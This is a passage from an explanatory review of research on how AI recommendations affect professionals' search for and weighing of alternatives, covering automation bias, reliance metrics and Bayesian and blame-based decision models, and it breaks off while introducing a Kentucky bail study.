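# How reliance on AI recommendations affects professionals' openness to alternatives

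## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Doctors, pilots, judges, recruiters and many other professionals now make decisions with an AI recommendation in front of them. A recommendation is a specific answer, ranking or course of action that a system proposes to the person who decides, such as a probable diagnosis for a scan or a ranking of job applications. The person can accept, change or reject it. Romeo and Conti observe in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) that full automation is often neither practical nor desirable in medicine, law and business. Lawmakers also rely heavily on human oversight, which does little good if the overseer has stopped considering alternatives.

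That worry has a strong form and a weak form. The strong claim is that people who use AI advice heavily become less open to other views because, over months or years, they lose the habit of looking for alternatives, even when they work without AI. The weak claim is only that a person who sees a recommendation searches for fewer alternatives when making that decision than they would have without it.

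Most of the evidence bears on the weak claim. As de Jong points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most experiments on AI-assisted decisions consist of a single session. Researchers measure accuracy and reliance (how far the final decision follows the recommendation) straight afterwards, so these experiments can't show whether an effect lasts. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice round and no feedback on whether participants were right.

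Study participants are often not professionals. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) cites an earlier survey of the field, which found that researchers often use tasks from medicine, finance and criminal justice but rarely recruit experts. In about a third of the studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) covers, researchers simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

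Even if one AI recommendation narrows one decision, it doesn't follow that thousands of them make a professional less open in general, because people can also learn from repeated use. Berger and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to do better, relative to whichever was better alone, in studies that told participants the right answer after each case than in studies that did not. This evidence is tentative because it comes from comparing different studies, and it concerns performance, not openness. Still, doctors may well grow more watchful if they regularly learn which recommendations were wrong, though they may not if they never find out. To test the strong claim, a researcher would have to examine how people reason without the AI, before and after a long period of use. According to de Jong, even the studies that follow people over repeated sessions have looked at trust and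 reliance instead.

### Engagement with alternatives

"Openness" is too loose to test, so a narrower term is needed. "Engagement with alternatives" covers four behaviours: generating other options, looking for evidence, weighing evidence against the favoured option, and being ready to revise.

A single case can show how these terms differ. It is a vignette (a written case used in place of a real one) from an experiment that Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reported in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. A 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen and blames it on stress. He was treated for a duodenal ulcer two years ago and had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago. He smokes heavily and has drunk a lot. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis of the liver. The experiment did not involve AI, but we can suppose that an AI recommendation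 proposes a returning ulcer.

Generating other options means thinking of diagnoses besides the ulcer, such as cirrhosis, gallstones or a tumour. They don't have to be likely, but doctors seldom look for a disease they haven't thought of. To look for evidence, the doctor feels the abdomen, asks how much the man drinks and orders liver tests. In this case the doctor finds a liver with an irregular surface, small spider-shaped blood vessels on the chest and some swelling at the ankles. Weighing evidence against the favoured option means counting these findings against the ulcer, which explains none of them, rather than dismissing them as unrelated. Readiness to revise shows in whether the doctor then drops the ulcer diagnosis or writes it down anyway.

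A professional can show one of these behaviours without the others. A doctor may list five diagnoses and investigate none of them, or run every test and then explain the results away. An AI recommendation could also increase one behaviour while reducing another. If the system had proposed cirrhosis to a doctor who was thinking only of ulcers, it would have added an option, even if the doctor then stopped looking. So anyone who reports that AI "narrows" or "widens" thinking has to say which behaviour changed, and each behaviour needs its own measure.

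### Automation bias, anchoring and premature closure

Research on these effects in people who work with automation began in the cockpit. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared crews' use of paper and electronic checklists during a simulated engine shutdown. The results suggested that crews gather less information when they read the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of from the aircraft's own systems. Kathleen Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka then spent several years studying what they called automation bias. In a 1998 study of pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is thus the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching for and checking information oneself.

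Automation bias leads to two types of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. A doctor makes a commission error by treating the lawyer for an ulcer because the software proposed one, even though the man's irregular liver can be felt on examination. If the software also screens blood tests and does not flag his high bilirubin, a doctor who misses it as a result makes an omission error.

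*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students worked through simulated flights, tracking a target, watching gauges and responding to points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six events out of 100. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain their errors.

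Participants either had not looked at the gauges or had looked and trusted the aid more. To find out which, Skitka wrote scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told participants how reliable each was. Participants no longer preferred the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was −0.01 in a scenario about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear plant. This suggests that people fail to look for evidence rather than fail to weigh it properly, at least among students making imaginary choices from stated percentages.

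In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Training can reduce it, though. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who had learned beforehand about the two types of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at catching what the aid had failed to flag. The bias also doesn't appear in every study. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments and found three in which people mainly followed the advice that fitted what they already thought.

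Anchoring is the tendency of the first answer a person considers to pull their final judgment toward it, and it can happen without AI. If a doctor reads "ulcer" on the screen before meeting the patient, the anchor is the software's answer, but if the doctor settles on a diagnosis before consulting the software, the anchor is their own. Anchoring can therefore make a person cling to an AI recommendation or resist it. It can also persist through a thorough search, so a doctor can run every test and still favor the ulcer diagnosis more than the results warrant.

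Premature closure is accepting a hypothesis early and then giving little thought to the alternatives. Researchers have usually inferred it from other signs, such as incomplete lists of the patient's problems. Al Essa and colleagues measured reading time instead. They gave 58 medical students 12 vignettes and put a misleading detail, such as a lawyer's old prostate cancer, at the start of the text, at the end, or nowhere. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.27 without the detail and 0.11 when it came at the start. Students also spent about 11% less time per word on the text when the detail came at the start.

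When the detail came at the end, the students fell for it almost as often, but their reading time did not drop by a statistically significant amount. So a wrong answer alone does not show that someone stopped looking. The shorter reading time is also ambiguous, as Al Essa and colleagues concede, because students may have read on quickly to confirm their first idea. The students had also been instructed to hurry and told that first impressions are often correct. The experiment did not involve AI, so it is evidence that people can settle on an answer early without it.

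### Why agreement with an AI proves little

If a doctor accepts nine out of ten AI recommendations, we can't tell from that rate alone whether the doctor thinks critically, because the advice may be right nine times out of ten. Skitka's students made errors with the aid that they would hardly ever have made without it, but they still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100, compared with 84 for the students who worked alone.

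In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes two ways clinicians can come to agree with an AI system. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the system's output as one piece of evidence and investigates any conflict between the two. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the clinician's judgment, and the clinician resolves conflicts by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a scale, not as observed types of clinician. Clinicians at both ends record the same diagnosis when the AI is right, so distinguishing them requires cases where it is wrong or a record of how they reached the diagnosis.

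The unaided baseline is what the same or similar professionals decide without the AI. Those decisions can be poor. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million adult outpatients a year in the United States. In two trials, doctors missed less, on the whole, when they had AI support. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. In a trial of colonoscopy, doctors with AI support found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it.

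Disagreeing with an AI recommendation does not necessarily mean a professional has reasoned well, either. Sánchez also reports a randomised trial in which physicians worked through diagnostic vignettes. Those with access to GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system that produces text), scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. However the physicians used its answers, they missed most of its advantage.

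Many researchers avoid the problem of good advice by deliberately giving people bad advice and counting how many accept it. Romeo and Conti found this to be the most common measure of automation bias in the experiments they reviewed. The count still needs to be compared with how often people make the same error unaided. If 40 out of 100 doctors accept a wrong recommendation of "ulcer", and 30 out of 100 similar doctors would have said "ulcer" without the AI, the recommendation accounts for 10 of the errors, not 40. Over-reliance in the strict sense means following a wrong recommendation when the person could have decided better alone, and counting agreement doesn't show whether they could have.

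### What each kind of study can show

A doctor with a trustworthy recommendation and a full waiting room can reasonably consider fewer alternatives. To work out how many fewer, a formal model starts with assumptions about how reliable the advice is, what one more test costs and what the expert believed beforehand. The modeller then derives the point at which a sensible expert would stop searching. The mathematics cannot show whether those assumptions hold in any actual clinic.

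Experiments are the best way to test cause and effect. If researchers randomly choose who sees a recommendation, and those who see it look at less evidence, the recommendation is very probably the reason. Some researchers record which options and evidence people examine, while others only compare final answers after right and wrong advice. Most use vignettes, short sessions and decisions without consequences, so their results bear mainly on the weak claim.

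Field records, such as hospital logs and caseworkers' files, offer a better chance of testing the strong claim because they come from real decisions and can span years. But they seldom show what the professional would have decided alone. Comparing decisions before and after an AI is introduced also mixes the AI's effect with those of other changes over the same period, so Sánchez treats findings from such comparisons as signals rather than demonstrations.

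Surveys reach many more people and occupations, and they can cover habits that logs don't record. But heavy users of AI may have differed from light users before they started using it, and people don't reliably report their own reasoning. When the pilots in the 1998 study explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared.

Group-level analyses compare how similar the texts, ideas or conclusions are among people who used AI and among people who did not. Every consultant in a firm might consider more options while the firm's reports grow more similar, because everyone got the extra options from the same system. Studying each consultant separately would miss that similarity, though the finished reports show little about what each consultant considered and rejected.

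## How engagement with alternatives is measured

The easiest way to study the effect of an AI recommendation is to compare a person's answers before and after seeing it, which requires only those two answers and the AI's. Recording how people work takes more effort, but it can show whether they considered other options.

### Recording how people decide

The number of options a person has explored depends on what the researcher counts as one option. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four problems, such as a line of thunderstorms across the planned route. Ten pilots had to sketch new routes themselves, ten could also ask a computer for one, and ten saw the computer's suggestion immediately. Going north of the storm was one class of solution and going south was another, and each class contained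 many specific routes. A pilot who drew three northern routes had explored three specific routes but one class. On the first problem, four of the ten pilots without computer suggestions explored both classes, and none of the other 20 did. Six of those ten explored more than one specific route, compared with one of the ten in each of the other groups.

Both counts include only routes that a pilot drew on the screen. One pilot talked about the tailwinds on a southern route but never drew it, so neither count includes it. A higher count does not guarantee a better choice. On the second problem, eight of the ten pilots who sketched drew routes on both sides of the storm, more than in either of the other groups. Four of the ten then chose a southern route, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

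Researchers can check whether people looked for evidence by logging the information they open. On the first problem, the three groups of pilots opened much the same displays. Nine or ten pilots in each group looked at the radar, and five to seven looked at the winds. The only clear difference was in the map of jet routes, which all ten pilots who sketched opened, compared with five of those who saw an automatic suggestion. But the pilots who sketched needed that map to draw a route, so the gap partly reflects how the tool worked. A log also can't show how people interpreted the information, such as whether a doctor who opened the lawyer's liver tests treated them as evidence against an ulcer.

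Eye tracking shows what people look at, including information they can see without opening anything. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) observed 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The physicians wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes. They chose drug doses, saw an AI recommendation that was either safe or unsafe, and could then change the doses. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, for the mannequin, the monitor, the paper chart and the AI screen. Because people look at large objects more often by chance, the researchers also compared each object's share of the gaze with the share expected from its size.

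In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between how often physicians looked at the screen and how far they moved toward the advice, but with 19 physicians they could easily have missed a modest one. A long look may mean that a physician is checking the advice or being persuaded by it, and eye tracking records the same thing in both cases. The equipment also limits who can take part, because physicians had to carry a laptop in a backpack and researchers could collect gaze data only from those whose pupils the eye-tracking glasses could detect.

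Asking people to think aloud as they work comes closest to showing how they weigh evidence. In a study by Layton and colleagues, pilots who sketched their own routes talked about what would happen if the storm moved further north than forecast. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at its suggestion on the national map and concluded that it seemed fine. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for this, because drawing a route one leg at a time made pilots zoom in on the spot where it passed close to the storm, and there they began to doubt the forecast. The final routes alone would have shown only that many of the pilots who sketched kept further from the storm.

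However, speaking during a task can change how people approach it, and it gives them one more thing to do. Nagendran and colleagues also note that researchers usually have to sort the recordings into themes because they don't yield numbers directly. People leave things out, so a pilot who never mentions the wind may still have thought about it.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward the AI's estimate:

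weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The AI estimates 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist kept the original estimate, and a weight of 1 means the pathologist adopted the AI's.

Splitting the difference, which gives a weight of 0.5, is often sensible, even if it may look like weak judgment. If the true figure is 42%, the pathologist's first estimate of 30% was 12 points too low and the AI's estimate of 50% was 8 points too high. Their average, 40%, is only 2 points off because the errors partly cancel out. If two estimates are equally accurate, have no consistent bias and err independently, averaging them halves the expected squared error compared with using either one alone.

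The more accurate source deserves more weight. For independent, unbiased estimates, the best weight for the advice is the expert's average squared error divided by the sum of the expert's and the AI's average squared errors. This weight is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, if the AI's typical error is half the expert's, and 0.2 if it is twice the expert's. Judging whether a given weight is too high therefore requires knowing how accurate the expert and the AI are.

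Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this approach with 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They cite earlier work in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward advice on average, although 50% would generally be rational for well-meant, independent advice. The pathology experts moved about halfway, which the researchers interpret as moderate anchoring on the AI. But an average near 50% could reflect either anchoring or sensible averaging. A better test is whether people move almost as far toward bad advice as toward good advice.

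The weight is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are very close, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, a pathologist who goes from 49 to 52 after seeing an AI estimate of 50 gets a weight of 3. Someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers often change negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which hides how strongly some people reacted.

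Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a version that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance from the first estimate to the final one by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. The original example still scores 0.5. But because this version ignores direction, a pathologist who rejects the advice can score the same as one who partly accepts it. If the first estimate is 30 and the AI says 50, moving down to 20 and moving up to 35 both score 0.25.

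### Harmful reversals and the denominator problem

When a question has a correct answer, researchers usually ask people to decide, show them the AI's answer and let them decide again. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this kind of procedure. It lets researchers count harmful reversals, in which a person abandons a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI.

Suppose an expert judges whether each of 100 scans shows cancer, then sees the AI's answers and makes a final decision on each scan. The AI corrects 20 of the expert's initial answers, and the expert accepts 15 of those corrections. The AI also contradicts 10 initial answers that were correct, and the expert keeps 6 of them.

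| Before the advice | Cases | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and AI both right | 60 | 60 right |
| Only the expert right | 10 | 6 right, 4 wrong |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 15 right, 5 wrong |
| Neither right | 10 | 10 wrong |

The expert's accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, slightly above the AI's 80%. Yet in 4 cases, the expert replaces a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. These harmful reversals are 4% of all cases, but 40% of the 10 cases in which one was possible.

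Both percentages are correct. The 4% is how often a hospital can expect harmful reversals across all cases, and the 40% is how often the expert gives up a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. The lower figure depends heavily on the quality of the AI. If a better system contradicted only 1 of the expert's correct answers per 100 cases, an expert who still gave up 40% of them would make 0.4 harmful reversals per 100 cases instead of 4, without being any more careful.

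Published figures can mislead in the same way. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of about 7% for pathology experts, dividing 38 harmful reversals by all 560 decisions made with AI. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians answering dermatology questions gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that an LLM contradicted, or 35%. The physicians' rate is higher only because its denominator is narrower. As a share of all 736 of their decisions, those 17 cases are about 2%, which is lower than the pathology experts' 7%.

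The 40% figure is often imprecise because it rests on few cases. With 4 reversals in 10 opportunities, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 74%. Researchers can include more wrong advice to get more opportunities, but that raises the rate per 100 decisions, which is then a poor guide to a clinic where the AI is usually right.

Timing and cut-offs also affect the count. The pathology experts made their unaided estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, so some might have changed their answers on a second look even without the AI. To allow for this, a study needs a group that judges the same cases twice without advice. Rosbach and colleagues also classed each percentage estimate as right or wrong by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%. If the true figure is 60%, a drop from 26% to 24% counts as a reversal, but a drop from 60% to 30% does not.

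Even a genuine harmful reversal may have been a reasonable decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications that get the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so researchers who judge reliance by the outcome would call the same decision appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to judge it by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person could know at the time. That is fairer, but researchers then have to estimate how accurate the AI and the person each are on that kind of case.

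### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

Counting only harmful reversals would favour a person who never listens to the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed two rates in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is how often the person adopts the AI's answer when only the AI was right at first. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when only they were right at first. The expert in the example scores 75% (15 of 20) on the first and 60% (6 of 10) on the second.

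Someone who followed every recommendation would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and someone who never changed an answer would score the reverse. The person who followed every recommendation would still be right in 80 of the 100 cases, only one fewer than the expert, so accuracy barely distinguishes them. The two rates also show whether people can tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with the expert, the expert switched in 75% of the cases where the AI was right and 40% of those where it was wrong. Someone who couldn't tell the difference would switch equally often in both.

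That comparison casts doubt on a result from Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations of the AI's answers, participants kept 72% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. The researchers took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But when the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 30% of the time if it was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong, so they seem to have resisted good and bad advice about equally. With explanations, these figures were 39% and 31%, which suggests that participants told good advice from bad slightly better.

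Researchers use several other scores as well. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for three of them: the agreement fraction (how often the final answer matches the AI's), the switch fraction (how often people change to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it) and accuracy after initial disagreement. The same 100 cases give very different results:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
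| Agreement fraction | (60 + 15 + 4 + 10) / 100 | 89% |
| Switch fraction | (15 + 4) / 30 | 63% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | (15 + 6) / 30 | 70% |
| Relative AI reliance | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Share of wrong advice followed | (4 + 10) / 20 | 70% |

Many researchers call the last row over-reliance, though it includes the 10 cases in which the expert had already made the same mistake as the AI. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out of their two rates, along with the 60 in which both were right. They argue that if the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell from the final answer which of them the person relied on. That is a good reason, but leaving these cases out removes 70 of the 100. An AI that confirms a doctor's wrong diagnosis may stop the doctor from looking further, and the two rates would not measure this effect.

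Combining the rates into one score causes a different problem, because if most advice is right, people can raise the score by following more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. As the paper cautions, the improvement did not show that people had become better at spotting errors.

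### The decision threshold

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates how well people tell cases apart from how readily they say yes. It uses two scores:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

decision threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, such as the share of cancers that a radiologist reports. F is the false-alarm rate, such as the share of healthy scans on which the radiologist reports cancer. Z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative threshold means the person leans toward saying yes, and a positive one means they lean toward saying no.

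Suppose a radiologist working alone reports 69% of cancers and raises false alarms on 31% of healthy scans. Sensitivity is 1 and the threshold is 0. With AI advice, the radiologist reports 84% of cancers but raises false alarms on 50% of healthy scans. Sensitivity is still 1, so the radiologist is no better at telling cancerous scans from healthy ones, but the threshold has fallen to −0.5, which means the radiologist now reports cancer on weaker evidence. If half the scans show cancer, accuracy falls only from 69% to 67%.

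In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found such a shift among 290 members of the public, who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. The three groups that received AI recommendations had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the group without AI, although accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. A fifth group explored the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation, and its threshold was not significantly different from the unaided group's.

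A lower threshold is not always worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". They estimated the unaided threshold at 1.16, which means that people without AI leaned strongly toward no. Those with recommendations leaned that way a little less. Whether this change does harm depends on how serious a miss and a false alarm are. The threshold also does not show how people weighed the evidence, because it is calculated entirely from their answers. If an AI recommends yes too often, anyone who simply copies it will appear to have a low threshold.

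### What people report about themselves

Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 also asked participants to rate their confidence, their trust in the AI, its usefulness or similar measures. These ratings are a poor substitute for observing behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it and 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations. The intensive care physicians rated the AI's explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful they found an explanation and how much they looked at it.

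Trust is also different from reliance. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that the advice is the best available. In their experiment, average trust was almost the same with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), although participants adopted more good corrections when they had explanations. Ratings are still useful for measuring how confident people feel, which their answers alone don't show.

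### Which behaviours each measure reaches

None of these measures covers all four behaviours well. In the table, "partly" means that researchers have to infer the behaviour or depend on what people choose to say.

| Measure | Generating options | Looking for evidence | Weighing evidence | Readiness to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options counted | Yes | No | No | No |
| Information opened | No | Yes | No | No |
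| Eye movements | No | Yes | No | No |
| Thinking aloud | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Weight of advice | No | No | No | Toward the AI only |
| Harmful reversals and Schemmer's two rates | No | No | No | Toward the AI only |
| Decision threshold | No | No | Partly | No |
| Self-report | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Revision toward the AI's answer is a limited measure of openness. A person who drops a first answer for the AI's may have considered only that one alternative. Most two-step experiments end at this point, so they don't test whether the person would give up the AI's answer if new evidence contradicted it.

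Scores based on answers also cannot distinguish careful agreement from careless agreement. In the 60 cases where the AI confirms a correct answer, a radiologist who goes back to the scan would get the same score as one who clicks "accept" within two seconds. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* therefore presents eye tracking as a complement to such scores for chest X-rays, because it can show whether readers returned to the image.

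## What formal models predict about when an expert stops looking

A radiologist who accepts an AI recommendation within two seconds may be careless, or may have correctly judged that a longer look would not change the decision. Formal models can help distinguish these cases by calculating how much a longer look was worth.

### What one more test is worth

Information improves a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. Suppose the doctor treating the lawyer with abdominal pain has narrowed the diagnosis to an ulcer or cirrhosis, and thinks an ulcer is 60% likely. One more test would give the right answer 80% of the time, whichever disease the man has. Without the test, the doctor should treat an ulcer and will be right 60% of the time. If the test points to an ulcer, the probability of an ulcer rises to 86%. If it points to cirrhosis, the probability of an ulcer drops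 to 27%, and the doctor should treat cirrhosis instead. The doctor follows the test either way, and accuracy rises to 80%.

Now suppose an AI recommends "ulcer", and the doctor thinks it is right 90% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by the strength of the new evidence:

odds of an ulcer = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 13.5

Odds of 13.5 to 1 mean an ulcer is 93% likely. A test result pointing to cirrhosis would divide the odds by 4 (0.8 / 0.2), leaving an ulcer 77% likely. The doctor would treat an ulcer whatever the test showed, so even a free test has no value for this decision. The same is true whenever the doctor thinks the AI is right more than about 73% of the time.

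But if the AI is actually right only 60% of the time on cases like this one, the doctor should put the probability of an ulcer at 69%, not 93%. The test could then still change the decision, so skipping it lowers accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

| Situation | Probability of an ulcer | Right without the test | Right with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| AI recommends "ulcer" and is 90% accurate | 93% | 93% | 93% |
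| AI recommends "ulcer" and is 60% accurate | 69% | 69% | 80% |

The same mistake leads to a larger loss when the AI contradicts the doctor. If the 60%-accurate system had recommended "cirrhosis", the two diseases would be equally likely, and a doctor who followed it without testing would give up 30 points.

Just making the doctor run the test would not help. A doctor who still thinks the AI is 90% accurate would treat a result pointing to cirrhosis as a probable test error and stay with the ulcer diagnosis. Overestimating the AI's accuracy distorts how the doctor weighs evidence as much as how the doctor searches for it.

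Knowing the AI's average accuracy doesn't prevent this mistake either. A system could be right in 97.5% of the easier four-fifths of cases and 60% of the rest, which averages out at 90%. A doctor who knew only that average would still skip the test in the hard cases, where it is needed. In an experiment on sepsis, for example, the AI's advice was weaker in complex cases. To search sensibly, the doctor has to know which kinds of cases the AI handles less well and be able to recognise them.

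### Advice that repeats the expert's own evidence

The calculation assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the test's errors and of whatever initially made the doctor 60% sure, but often they aren't. An AI given the same medical history as the doctor may recommend "ulcer" because of a past ulcer that the doctor already had in mind.

Suppose the history alone moved the doctor from 50% to 60%, and the AI's recommendation is based only on that same history. The recommendation adds no information, so the doctor should stay at 60%. A doctor who counts the history twice will arrive at 69%. A weaker test, one that is right 65% of the time, would then seem useless, because no result could bring the probability of an ulcer below 50%. At the correct 60%, the same test would have raised accuracy by 5 points.

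Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this double counting does more harm than the advice does good. In their model, the expert and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of evidence, and "overlap" is the share of the AI's information that the expert already has. Seeing the advice never makes decisions worse for an expert who combines all the evidence correctly, but even informative advice can do so for one who treats it as independent. For the second kind of expert, the advice still helps when overlap is low. With moderate overlap, only a strong AI improves the expert's decisions, and a weak one makes them worse. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the expert or the AI decide alone. In the model, overlap stays roughly constant as the AI becomes more accurate.

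There is good evidence that professionals make this error. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. Some radiologists judged the same patients under both conditions, which let the researchers compare their revised beliefs with a Bayesian calculation. They fitted a formula of this form:

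log odds after the advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (expert's own evidence)

An ideal reasoner gives the AI's evidence (b) and their own reading (d) a weight of 1 each, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading (b < d). They also treated its estimate as independent of that reading, although the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray.

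The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged by the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, but access to it didn't improve their accuracy on average. Access improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. According to the researchers' analysis, the harm can be explained by radiologists neglecting the overlap between the AI's information and their own, but not by underweighting alone, because someone who gives good advice too little weight still gains from it.

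Unlike the doctor who puts the AI at 90%, these radiologists moved toward the advice, but less than they should have. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses their data alongside a new experiment, also finds that people put too little weight on the AI in both. So models that start from excessive trust describe a possible professional, but perhaps not the typical one.

### When departing from the advice is costly

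An expert can also follow a recommendation while believing it is probably wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default, with a penalty for departing from it. Its main example is a judge who must release or jail a defendant before trial. The judge can err by jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble or by releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court. If the algorithm had recommended jail, a mistaken release also brings the judge a personal penalty, such as an audit, bad publicity or regret.

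The judge releases a defendant if

risk ≤ J / (J + R + B)

where J is the cost of jailing someone needlessly, R is the cost of a release that goes wrong, and B is the extra blame for having overruled the algorithm. Suppose J is 1 and R is 3. Without blame, the judge releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less. If B is 4, the limit falls to 12.5%. A judge who has studied the file, taken the recommendation into account and put the risk at 20% will now jail the defendant. The judge's beliefs are sound, and asking the judge to think harder would not change the outcome.

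McLaughlin and Spiess don't model the search for evidence, but their result implies that blame can discourage it. Suppose the judge puts the risk at 40% after a recommendation to jail, and a call to the defendant's employer might lower it to 20%. The call could lead to release if blame weren't a factor. With blame, the judge would jail the defendant even at 20%, and so has no reason to call. The call could still help the defendant, which makes this case different from the doctor's useless test.

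McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that people follow a recommendation more often as the penalty for departing from it rises, and that their decisions get worse because they stop acting on information only they have. The effect tends to be larger when the case is uncertain, and a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that an algorithm should sometimes return "don't know", so that the person decides borderline cases without a default. They acknowledge that pressure to follow the algorithm could improve decisions if the judge cared too little about one type of error to begin with.

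A policy change in Kentucky allowed a test with real judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Judges could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether each defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. The risk level alone determined the recommendation, so it gave judges no new information about the defendant. If judges used algorithms only for information, adding the recommendation should have had no effect.

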